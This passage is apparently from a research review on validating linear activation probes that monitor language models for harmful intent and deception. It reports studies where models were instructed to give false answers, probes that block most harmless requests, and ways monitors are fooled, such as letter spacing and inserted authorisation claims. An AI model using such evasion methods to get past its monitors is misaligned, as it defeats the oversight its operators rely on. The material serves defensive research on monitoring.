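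Further confounds probably remain. On Gemma-4-31B, the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, so something that the tests don't cover must have lowered its score. The new probe did worst on fictional characters on all three models. With a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma-3-27B, perhaps because the models' training text describes that world so extensively that its facts mix with real ones. The study also covers only single replies after an explicit prompt, while models in use can drift into a character over a long conversation.

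The score of 0.976 is the average of 15 AUROCs, one for each character. Each AUROC compares only answers given after the same character's prompt. As with pair ranking, a high score therefore doesn't show that one threshold would work for all the characters.

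## Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A monitor for misuse has to distinguish a request to spread malware from a request to analyse it, even when the two share most of their words. *The Illusion of Intent*, an abstract on the ICML 2026 website, argues that linear probes often fail at this because they act as sophisticated keyword counters. Probes for malicious intent often score almost perfectly, even on datasets they weren't trained on. But when the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models.

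A score that far below chance means the ranking reversed, so the two classes still differed systematically after the removal. The abstract doesn't give a cause, but perhaps the harmful prompts lost more words than the harmless ones, and the remaining fragments looked unlike anything harmful in the training data.

Removing words is also a crude test because it can remove the harm along with the cue. Without its last word, "How do I build a bomb?" is not a dangerous request, so even a perfect detector of harm would stop flagging it.

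The abstract's second test avoids this problem by using harmful and harmless prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent. Here is an invented example, for an AI agent that manages a company's network:

- Harmless: "Lock out the intruder and send the new password to the administrator."
- Harmful: "Lock out the administrator and send the new password to the intruder."

Both requests contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that counts words must give them the same score. A language model's activations also depend on word order, so a probe could in principle tell the requests apart. According to the abstract, this test exposed further weaknesses in standard probes.

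The proposed method, Contrastive Intent Probing, trains the probe on pairs of harmful and harmless requests to discourage it from learning shortcuts. The abstract reports that in a "preliminary pilot study", this training made probes substantially more robust on pairs with the same vocabulary. It gives no figures and doesn't specify the training loss. If the loss depends only on the difference within each pair, the probe could score the harmful request above the harmless one in every pair and still misclassify individual prompts.

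### Catching the harm and blocking the work

Schwarz measured how large that gap can be, using the 450 manually reviewed pairs described earlier. The main experiment used the pairs only for testing. Schwarz trained the probes on broad data (100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca) and used the mean-difference direction. Schwarz represented each request as a single vector containing the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens.

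Schwarz used another 200 requests from the same two datasets to choose the layer and to set a threshold that about 95% of the harmful requests scored above. The probe, layer and threshold then stayed fixed.

These probes appeared to work very well on a broad test of 320 further AdvBench requests and 250 harmless questions from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions with alarming words. AUROC was 0.996–0.999 on all five models. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 311 of the 320 harmful requests and blocked none of the harmless questions. No probe blocked more than three harmless questions, even though Wang and colleagues had found that probes for malicious prompts learn trigger words.

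The main set of 70 pairs gave a very different result. The last three columns of the table are counts out of 70:

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
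| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

The probes ranked 83–93% of the pairs correctly and caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69–99% of the harmless partners. On Llama, the probe let through one of 140 requests, so it performed almost the same as a rule that blocks everything. A developer who looked only at the XSTest result would not have seen this problem.

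The questions in one harmless set use violent words about innocent subjects, such as how to kill a Python process. The other set, the harmless requests from the matched pairs, is about malware and other dangerous subjects. A probe that detects dangerous subjects would allow the first set and block the second, which fits these results.

Schwarz also re-paired the harmless requests at random within each of ten request categories, leaving the scores unchanged. On Llama, the share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 83% to 71%, close to the 70% that the AUROC of 0.701 implies for a harmful and a harmless request picked at random. Pairing requests from the same category therefore helped very little on Llama, but matching their specific topic and phrasing helped a lot. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the share fell only from 93% to 88%, which could be due to chance.

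The other three collections, of 120, 217 and 43 pairs, gave similar results. The probes caught 84–100% of harmful requests and blocked 47–100% of harmless ones. On the smallest collection, the Llama probe blocked all 86 requests.

Schwarz also checked whether mislabelled requests could explain the false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled each of the 900 requests without access to the manual labels, and its labels matched 94.2% of them. Dropping every pair with a disputed label changed no AUROC by more than about 0.02. But one person assigned all the manual labels, and the model was given the same definition of harm, so the check can't reveal a flaw in that definition.

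### Moving the threshold and changing the classifier

A threshold chosen on AdvBench may be too low for requests about dangerous subjects. To test this, Schwarz kept the probes but chose a new threshold from some of the matched pairs and applied it to the others. The average of the two error rates was still 23–33%. On Llama, that means 46 wrong decisions out of 140, compared with 70 expected from guessing. The threshold explains part of the failure, but the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap too much for any single threshold to work well.

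Replacing the mean difference with another classifier changed which errors the probes made. Schwarz trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network on the same broad data and the same activation vectors. Each got its own threshold by the same rule. On Llama, this gave the following counts:

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
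|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Logistic regression | 37 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Support vector machine | 14 of 70 | 1 of 70 |
| Small neural network | 20 of 70 | 1 of 70 |

Across the five models, the three additional classifiers blocked 0–21% of the paired harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones. They had caught 92–97% of the held-out AdvBench requests, so the drop in detection was as hard to predict as the false alarms.

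The matched requests lie in a region the training data doesn't cover. AdvBench contains blatantly harmful requests and Alpaca contains innocuous ones, with little between them. Each method places its threshold in that gap. The mean-difference threshold happened to fall below nearly all the matched requests, while the other thresholds fell above many of the harmful ones.

Logistic regression ranked the requests better than the mean difference did for every model, with an AUROC of 0.799–0.893 on the 70 pairs. With a threshold chosen on matched pairs, its average error was 16–30%. This fits the earlier argument that pooled logistic regression can reduce the weight on variation shared by both classes, but AdvBench and Alpaca contain few examples of the variation that matters here.

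### Training on the right contrast

The models could apparently distinguish the harmful request in a pair from the harmless one. When Schwarz gave Qwen 2.5 32B both requests and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil, it answered correctly in 97.7% of 302 trials, which covered 151 pairs in both orders. The probe trained on broad data ranked only 87.4% of those pairs correctly. The model's task was easier because it was given both requests together, but its accuracy suggests that a better probe could find a usable signal.

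Probes separated harmful from harmless requests better when they were trained on the matched pairs themselves. Schwarz divided the 70 pairs into five groups, keeping the two requests in each pair together, then trained on four groups (56 pairs on average) and tested on the fifth. AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995 on the three models in this experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The average error was 4–11% with a threshold chosen on the training pairs. Logistic regression did at least as well as the two more flexible classifiers on nearly every measure, so a curved boundary wasn't necessary.

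Without further training, these probes also worked on the other large collections, with AUROCs of 0.972–0.982 on the 120 pairs and 0.930–0.973 on the 217 pairs. This rules out memorisation of the 70 topics, but all the collections follow the same rules and had the same reviewer, so they could still share subtler cues.

A developer may not have matched pairs for every topic, so Schwarz also built probes from a separate reference collection of 4,082 requests, none of them from the matched pairs. The collection is sorted into 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. The most successful probe was a whitened mean difference, fitted on 3,008 of these requests. These were too few to estimate the full covariance, so Schwarz first reduced each activation to at most 150 principal components.

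The whitened probe ranked all 70 pairs correctly on all three models, and its AUROC was 0.945–0.974. When Schwarz chose the threshold on matched pairs, the average error was 7–9%.

Much of the improvement may have come from other changes, since this probe also used different training data, the models' own chat format, and an average over tokens instead of a maximum. A method that compares projections at different layers used the same reference requests, chat format and averaging, but didn't use whitening to correct for covariance, and its AUROC was only 0.792–0.909. This suggests that whitening contributed, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

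### The same threshold on four collections

The average error of 7–9% still depended on matched pairs to choose the threshold. In a stricter test, Schwarz set the threshold on the 1,074 reference requests left out of fitting. At that threshold, the whitened probe caught 565 of 595 harmful reference requests and blocked one of 479 harmless ones, on each of the three models. Applied unchanged to the pairs, it did worse:

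| Collection | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reference requests | 95% | 0.2% |
| 70 pairs | 94–97% | 16–26% |
| 120 pairs | 83–88% | 6–13% |
| 217 pairs | 81–85% | 5–7% |
| 43 pairs | 81–91% | 9–14% |

This is far better than blocking 69 of 70 harmless requests. But on the main set, 11 to 18 of the 70 harmless requests would still be refused, and on the larger collections, roughly one harmful request in six would get through. The balance between these two errors also shifted across collections that followed the same rules, so a developer couldn't use one collection to predict how a fixed threshold would behave on another.

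A second method estimated the covariance separately for each request, using its 125 nearest neighbours in each class of the reference collection. It was less stable. Its AUROC on the 70 pairs was 0.943–0.964, but on the 217 pairs it caught only 56–70% of harmful requests while blocking 5–6% of harmless ones.

These figures may also be optimistic. Schwarz chose the two covariance methods for this test after seeing how well they ranked the matched pairs, and had already seen how they performed on the reference requests used to set the threshold.

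### Word counts do nearly as well

The success of matched training looks less impressive because a classifier that doesn't use activations also does well with it. Schwarz trained logistic regressions on counts of single words and two-word phrases, giving less weight to those that occur in many requests. When trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.976 on the broad test and 0.535 on the 70 pairs. When trained on the matched pairs, it reached 0.955 on held-out pairs. A version based on sequences of three to five characters reached 0.954.

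Even pairs that had passed a manual review for topic and structure contained enough one-sided vocabulary to predict most of the labels. The automated judge rated partners as sharing a topic in 92.9% of its judgments, but a request frame in only 72.1%.

Schwarz then tested whether activations add anything to the text features. Adding an activation-based prediction changed AUROC by −0.002 on two of the models and −0.005 on the third. All three 95% confidence intervals included zero, so there was no measurable gain.

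That result is hard to reconcile with the probes' own scores. Logistic probes trained on the matched pairs had AUROCs of 0.986 to 0.995 and made 5 to 12 errors in 140 decisions, while word counts had an AUROC of 0.955 and made 17 errors. Schwarz may have added a prediction from a weaker activation method. At most, activations improved AUROC by a few hundredths over word counts on these pairs.

The gap between the probes and the text classifiers was much larger with broad training data. On the same 70 pairs, mean-difference probes scored 0.701–0.860, while the two text classifiers scored 0.535 and 0.567. Activations therefore transferred better than words when the training data didn't contain the relevant contrast, but word counts worked nearly as well after training on that contrast.

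Comparing a probe with a word-count classifier measures how much a simple classifier gains from the language model's processing. The amount of information in each input doesn't explain the results, because the model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain anything about a request that the text doesn't determine. If word counts already score 0.955, a probe's score of 0.99 on the same pairs is weak evidence that it detects intent.

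### Intent or another set of cues

Schwarz's definition of a harmless request covers analysis, moderation, research, administration, prevention and authorised defence. Such requests tend to use verbs like "classify", "review" and "detect", while the harmful requests paired with them tend to use different verbs. A probe trained on these pairs could learn to detect the verbs instead of harmfulness, just as a probe trained on requests about bombs and cooking learns to detect chemistry.

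Unlike chemistry, which is incidental to harm, the verb often states the action that makes a request harmful or harmless, so a classifier that relies on it may be right for a good reason. Relying on this cue becomes a problem when it doesn't match the requested action, as in this invented request: "Classify these phishing emails by how many people each one fooled, then write a better version of the best one." Most of the vocabulary is analytical, but the user is asking for a new phishing email.

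Schwarz's cross-collection tests can't settle which of the two the activation probes learned, because the same kinds of legitimate work occur in every collection. It would help to train a word-count classifier on the 70 pairs and test it on the 217. If it scored well below the activation probes' 0.930–0.973, the probes would have learned something that transfers better than vocabulary. When a word appears mostly on one side, Wu and Wei put it on the other side in later pairs, which would also weaken the simplest cues before training.

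Matching one part of the input can strengthen the cues in another. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) studies models that take an image and text together, and pairs each of 198 photographs with one harmful and one harmless request. Each photograph appears once in each class, so a probe given only the photograph must score exactly 0.5. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given both the photograph and the request had an AUROC of 0.939, while one given the request and a plain grey canvas reached 0.965. On the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.907 and 0.936.

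The matched photographs prevented the probe from using the image as a shortcut. They also meant that the wording alone determined the label, so the dataset could no longer test whether a probe combines the wording with the image. A probe would have to combine them to detect, for example, a question about mixing two liquids that is dangerous only because of the bottles in the picture.

Probes on activations sometimes clearly outperform text-only classifiers. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained logistic probes on four base models with XSTest, which contains safe questions and unsafe counterparts that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos always tested on a type of question absent from training, together with its counterparts. The probes beat the best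 text-only classifier by 0.15–0.20 AUROC.

Holding out whole types of question probably explains much of the difference from Schwarz's result. Words that marked one type of safe question, such as computing terms, helped little with other types, whereas the vocabulary of legitimate work recurs throughout Schwarz's pairs. The language model's training also gives it general information about word meanings, which a classifier trained only on a few hundred questions lacks.

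XSTest doesn't test the harder distinction between harmful and harmless intentions towards the same target. Killing a Python process and killing a person are different topics, so a probe can classify the two requests correctly using only the meaning of "kill" in each.

On prompts from other sources, Tsatsos's probes were less convincing. Their lead over the text classifier ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. They also flagged 29–42% of 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench, which sound harmful but which the benchmark's own moderation step classified as safe. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

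Unusual spelling also affects probes. Schwarz inserted a space between every two letters of the requests and tested the broadly trained probe on Qwen 2.5 32B. At the same threshold, the probe caught 94.7% of the original harmful requests but 58.3% of the spaced ones. The model itself still picked the more harmful request in a pair in 98.3% of trials. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because the probe used only the first 64 tokens and the spaces pushed every request past that limit, while the model received each request in full.

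### When the text doesn't contain the answer

Even a perfect measure of what a request expresses may not determine whether it is harmful. Schwarz writes the label as a function of three things:

H = h(T, I, C)

The correct label for a request depends on its text, the user's intent, and the context, which includes the user's role, the target, and whether the user has permission. A probe on the request has access only to the text and whatever it reveals about intent and context, so it can't distinguish a penetration tester from a burglar if both send the same question about an electronic lock.

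An invented case shows how much this can cost. Suppose that 40% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones are ambiguous in this way, and that the ambiguous texts are the same in both classes. A perfect detector separates all the rest and puts the ambiguous requests in the middle. A random harmful request and a random harmless one are both ambiguous in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of comparisons, and the detector gets half of these right by chance. Therefore

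AUROC = 1 − 0.16/2 = 0.92

No classifier of the text can beat this score, even with more pairs, a larger model or a better training loss. The developer has to block 40% of the harmless requests to catch every harmful one, or miss 40% of the harmful requests to avoid blocking any harmless ones.

Schwarz's pairs mostly exclude requests whose wording doesn't settle whether they are harmful. The labelling rules count authorisation only if the request states it, and the reviewer had to mark a request as uncertain if the text left the action, target, permission or likely effect unclear. This makes the labels more reliable, but it may also be one reason why word counts work so well. The scores of 0.980–0.995 apply to requests that are clear from their wording, and the study doesn't estimate how common unclear requests are in real traffic.

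Claims of authorisation raise a different problem, because anyone can type that they have permission. If "authorised" appears mainly in the harmless members of the training pairs, attackers may be able to lower the probe's harm score by using the word. Removing the word from the pairs would prevent this, but the probe's score would then not reflect a claim that is often true and relevant.

The missing context could come from a part of the input that the user can't edit. In a dataset by Wu and Wei, each pair shows the same content with two policy clauses, one that the content violates and one that it doesn't, so a probe has to use both the content and the clause to predict the label. A developer could similarly pair one request with two account records, one showing verified permission to test the named system and one showing none. Nobody has yet published such a test on the requests in Schwarz's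 collections, and the probe would be only as reliable as the records.

Schwarz favours using authenticated evidence of role, ownership and permission directly in the decision, together with rate limits and human review. The other checks would still apply when the probe score was low, and a high score alone wouldn't override trusted information about the user. Schwarz didn't build or test such a system.

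## What pairing leaves in and how to test for it

A probe can rank held-out pairs almost perfectly and still rely on something other than the intended property. The pairs may lack variation that real text has, and the edit that turned one member into the other may leave a trace. Test pairs made by the same procedure have the same faults, so testing on them can't reveal the problem.

### Styles that the pairs don't contain

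Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions under an instruction to be honest and again under an instruction to give false answers. The probe, a logistic regression, used the activation at the last token of the answer. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, such as pirate speech, slang and formal academic prose, and tested the same probes on 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each style. The table gives AUROCs:

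| Model | Ordinary style | Mean of eight styles | Best style | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.820 (formal academic) | 0.499 (pirate) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.865 (Shakespearean) | 0.542 (robotic) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.672 (pirate) | 0.566 (sarcastic) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.544 (pirate) | 0.429 (robotic) |

The styles must have changed how honest and deceptive answers differ, because a fixed shift for each style can't explain this collapse. If pirate speech added the same vector to every activation, all the scores in that style would move equally and their ranking would stay the same.

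Kumar proposes that the two instructions led the models to word their answers differently, the probes learned this wording, and the style instructions overwrote it. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which would explain the decline from the 4B to the 27B model. It doesn't explain why the smallest model, which follows them poorly, lost more than the 4B model.

Kumar next trained probes for the 4B and 27B models on the ordinary answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data rather than from how the models represent deception.

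Within this second experiment, the varied training data added only about 0.06, because probes trained only on ordinary answers already scored 0.916 and 0.921 on the same unseen styles. In the first experiment, the ordinary probe for the 27B model had averaged only 0.485 on these four styles. Kumar attributes the later improvement to a change of layer, from 27 to 34. If that is right, changing the layer helped the 27B probe far more than adding styles did.

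Holding out whole styles, as Kumar did here, is a much better test than holding out a random share of the answers in every style. But each AUROC compares answers within one style, so a developer should also set the threshold on the training styles and count the errors it makes on the held-out ones.

Even a probe that passes both tests may detect the instruction to deceive instead of the lie. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The ordinary probes separated these correct answers from the honest ones as well as they did the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 on the 4B model. Kumar thinks this favours the explanation that the probes, including those trained on several styles, detect a deceptive prompt. Adding styles can't rule this out, because the deceptive answers in every style still follow an instruction to deceive.

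Probe performance also varies with the kind of lie. The 27B probe trained on ordinary answers had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. A developer who wants a general deception detector therefore has to hold out whole kinds of deception as well as whole styles.

An unreviewed forum analysis tested pairs that all had the same register, here meaning whether a sentence is a command or a statement. Its author took 20 pairs of commands, such as to write a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and computed the first principal component of their differences in six models. The author then used this component to score 80 sentences covering every combination of harmful or harmless content with command or statement form. Register explained 61.3% of the variance in the scores, and content explained 0.6% (η² = 0.613 and 0.006).

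This fits a limitation of methods that use only within-pair differences, which can miss the effects of features held constant in the training pairs. A developer can check for such effects by repeating the same measurement on sentences that combine each value of the property with each value of one of those features.

### Traces of the edit

Pairs for different properties often come from the same kind of edit, which could cause their directions to share a component. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 200 pairs for each of six properties by putting one of two contrasting sentences before the same question. For evaluation awareness, one sentence states that the answer will be scored, and the other presents the question as a casual one from a friend. The other properties include perceived risk, the effort the task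 requires and the audience's expertise.

Li and colleagues computed the mean difference for each of six properties, then the first principal component of those differences. This component explained 68–97% of the variance, and they interpret it as a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt. If they are right, a mean-difference probe for perceived risk would also respond to a request for simple words.

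This interpretation needs more evidence, because both members of each pair contain an added sentence, so the presence of an addition should cancel. A large first component also doesn't require a shared signal. If the six mean differences were all at right angles, and so had nothing in common, but one were five times as long as each of the others, the first component would still explain 84% of the variance by aligning with the longest one.

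Li and colleagues found that the weights of their logistic probes were nearly at right angles, with cosines of at most 0.25, and they take this as evidence that the six properties are independent. But even random directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosines also don't measure how a probe would respond to an edit unrelated to its property.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, ran that kind of control on agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They used 180 pairs from TraceSafe, a benchmark of agents' tool calls. Both members of a pair contain the same messages and final action, but the unsafe member is missing information from the description of the tool the agent calls. In one pair, the agent passes a user's login details to a function. The safe version names the parameters "username" and "password"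 and describes them, while the unsafe version names them "u" and "p" and describes neither.

A probe could rank these pairs by detecting any damaged tool description. To test this, Jiao and Anderson moved the edit to a tool that the agent never calls, matched for the length of its description and its position in the list. These are the results for a mean-difference direction at the best layer of Qwen3-4B, next to what a detector of any damage would score:

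| Comparison | Ranked correctly | Detector of any damage |
|---|---|---|
| Called tool damaged / no damage | 98.1% | about 98% |
| Unused tool damaged / no damage | 54.4% | about 98% |
| Called tool damaged / unused tool damaged | 95.6% | about 50% |

The direction doesn't respond to damage in general, but it might still respond to any change in the called tool, dangerous or not. A stricter control would edit that tool harmlessly, such as by renaming "username" to "account_name". The labels also reflect TraceSafe's judgment of what is hazardous, because nobody re-ran the agents to see whether the missing information caused a mistake.

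The same control works for ordinary requests. If a language model turned each harmful request into a harmless one, the builder can have the model rewrite the harmless version again, changing about as many words but keeping it harmless. The probe's score should change much less than it did for the original edit. CG-Probes used a comparison with paraphrases for the same reason.

### Different tokens, different directions

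The same model, layer and prompts can yield quite different directions depending on how activations are combined across tokens. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared two methods on four small instruction-tuned models. One takes the highest value of each activation dimension across the prompt's tokens. The other uses the activation at the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model answers.

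The directions from the two rules were about 73° apart on average, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.29. Llorente-Saguer calls them near-orthogonal, but that cosine is roughly ten times what is typical of random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Each direction also worked well on the other rule's activations. The direction from the highest values had a mean AUROC of 0.990 on its own activations and 0.983 on the other rule's, while the last-token direction had 0.991 and 0.940.

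Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. AUROC fell by 0.19–0.40 at the last token, but changed by at most 0.010 with the highest values from the unformatted prompts. It would therefore be a mistake to call the last-token direction the model's only harm direction. Some of the disagreement between the two rules may come from the highest-value rule itself, which can take each entry from a different token and produce a vector that matches no activation the model computes.

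These directions come from AdvBench and Alpaca prompts rather than matched pairs, so they may also reflect different confounds. Every AdvBench prompt ended in punctuation, usually a full stop, but only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts did. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed that punctuation before extracting activations. Otherwise, a probe on the last token of an unformatted AdvBench prompt would have read the activation at the punctuation mark.

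An unreviewed forum experiment suggests that the effect of format also depends on which tokens the probe averages over. Its author trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on 912 answers to questions about deliberate underperformance, using Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing each answer with a one-sentence template raised AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 when the probe averaged over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 when the probe averaged over the last four tokens. The template also removed the reasoning in the original answers, so format may not be the only cause.

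A builder can measure how much a probe depends on the token rule by training probes under two or more rules and comparing their errors on the same held-out prompts. AUROC alone may hide the differences. In Llorente-Saguer's four models, probes on the highest values from unformatted prompts and probes on the last token of formatted prompts both had high AUROCs, but at a 1% false-positive rate the first caught an average of 81.3% of harmful prompts and the second caught 90.8%.

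Comparing directions requires a baseline, because estimates from different samples will differ even under the same token rule. Jiao and Anderson split their pairs into two halves and estimated a direction from each. The cosine between the two estimates reached 0.81 on a Qwen model and 0.87 on a Llama model. Sampling noise would be unlikely to explain a much lower cosine between directions estimated under two different token rules.

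### Tracing a score difference to its entries

For a linear probe, the difference between two members' scores splits exactly into one contribution from each entry of the activation. Jiao and Anderson define the contribution of entry j as

aⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ⁺ − xⱼ⁻)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight, and xⱼ⁺ and xⱼ⁻ are the rescaled activations of the two members. The constant b cancels. If the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the members differ by (0.6, −0.2, 0.4), the contributions are 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. They add up to a score difference of 1.6, and 75% of it comes from the first entry.

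Jiao and Anderson applied this to a probe for unsafe agent behaviour, using 30 held-out pairs with damaged tool descriptions and 258 pairs in which one agent writes harmful content. The training labels recorded only whether a case was safe, not what kind of harm it contained. Yet 23 of the 2,560 entries accounted for half of the average score difference on the tool pairs and only 10.9% of the difference on the content pairs. On the content pairs, 16 entries accounted for half of the difference, and those 16 contributed only 0.7% of the difference on the tool pairs.

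The probe's single score therefore combines two largely separate signals, so good results on one kind of harm are little evidence about the other. A builder could also use this calculation to look for confounds, by comparing the contributions on real pairs with those on pairs that differ only in format or in an irrelevant edit. If the same entries account for the score differences in both kinds of pairs, the probe probably relies on the format or the edit.

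The split is exact for the probe's score, but a single entry may not match any recognisable concept. The split also leaves out everything the two members of a pair share, including the topic offset that causes errors on single prompts. To trace those errors, the builder can replace the partner's activation in the formula with the average activation of the training prompts.

### Readable but not used

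Jiao and Anderson also gave the tool pairs to three guard models, which are language models that other developers fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe. The guards' verdict scores ranked the pairs no better than chance, but a mean-difference direction inside the guards ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

A probe's direction can also be a poor guide to what the model uses, even when the probe's scores are accurate. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies probes fit with ordinary least squares, which does not penalize large weights. Sampling noise gives even a direction the model does not use a small covariance with the labels, and these probes can exploit that covariance.

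Suppose the model uses one axis of its activations and ignores a second. The first has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the labels. The second has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 with the labels, which arose by chance. If the axes don't covary, least squares divides each axis's covariance with the labels by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 10. On ordinary text, most of the variation in the probe's score still comes from the first axis, because activations barely vary along the second. But the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the second axis, and its cosine with the first is only 0.05.

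Steering along this direction would therefore have little effect along the axis that matters. A penalty that adds 0.01 to both variances changes the weights to about 0.50 and 0.10 and raises the cosine to 0.98. But sampling noise can't be the whole explanation, because *Pretty Linear Liars* found the same failure in a toy model even when the probe had every possible example.

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers often remove it and see whether the output changes. With a direction ŵ of length 1, the new activation is

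h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

If the builder rescaled the activations before training, they must first convert the weights back to the original scale by dividing each one by the standard deviation of its entry. Otherwise, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out, the formula removes a different direction from the one the probe scored.

Removing almost anything can disturb a model, so the test needs controls. *Refit the Probe* compares each probe direction with 200 control directions, and removing the probe direction reduced accuracy more than removing any of the controls. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a probe direction for truth and changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. As a control, it removed random features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, and the behaviour changed on only 0.7%.

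Combining these features' similarity to the probe with their influence on the output identified what the model relies on better than similarity alone. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's direction changed 6.8% of answers, while removing 16 that were both aligned with it and influential, as measured by gradients, changed 12.1%.

If removing the probe's direction changes the model's output, the model probably uses something along that direction, which could be the confound. For example, if a model answers multiple-choice questions differently from questions in other formats, removing the direction for format will also change its answers. If the output doesn't change, the model may still have the same information along other directions, or later layers may restore it.

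Training a new probe after removing a direction shows whether the information is gone. *Refit the Probe* found that, on formal tasks such as matching brackets, removing a direction could affect behaviour without erasing the target information. It concludes that removing one direction doesn't test whether the model needs the information.

Swapping coordinates within a pair is a gentler intervention than removal, which sets the coordinate along ŵ to 0, a value that ordinary text may never produce. If one member of a pair has a coordinate of 7 and its partner has 5, the researcher can give each the other's value and change nothing else. If the model uses the direction, each answer should move towards the partner's. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies removal and swapping to a small set of directions from pairs of questions that ask whether one event causes another or the reverse.

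Adding a direction does not conclusively show whether a model acts on the property it encodes. Li and colleagues could read the intended audience's expertise almost perfectly in the largest Qwen models they tested, but steering along that direction alone changed their behavioural score by less than 0.05. They concluded that the models encode the audience without acting on it. Yet when they added the directions for all six properties at once, the audience score of the 235-billion-parameter model rose by 0.85, the largest change in that experiment. The model may therefore act on the audience, although the other five directions may have caused the rise and the test used only 16 questions.

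### Checks in order

These checks start with the probe's score and end with the model's behaviour. Each supports a different claim, so passing a later one doesn't make up for failing an earlier one.

1. Keep both members of each pair in the same split and compare the probe with a text-only classifier. A clear lead supports the claim that the probe gains something from the model's processing.
2. Fix a threshold in advance and apply it to single prompts. Low error rates support the claim that the probe can judge a prompt without its partner.
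3. Hold out whole styles, formats and sources. Success supports the claim that the probe works beyond the kinds of text in its training data.
4. Make an irrelevant edit of the same size. A small change in score supports the claim that the probe doesn't simply detect editing.
5. Test examples in which the property conflicts with a likely confound, such as truth with compliance. Success supports the claim that the probe measures the property instead of that confound.
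6. Repeat the training with other token rules and separate halves of the pairs. Similar errors support the claim that the result doesn't depend on one choice or one sample.
7. Remove or swap the direction, compare the effect with that of control directions, and train a new probe on what remains. A larger effect than the controls supports the claim that the model uses the direction, and the new probe shows whether the information survives elsewhere.
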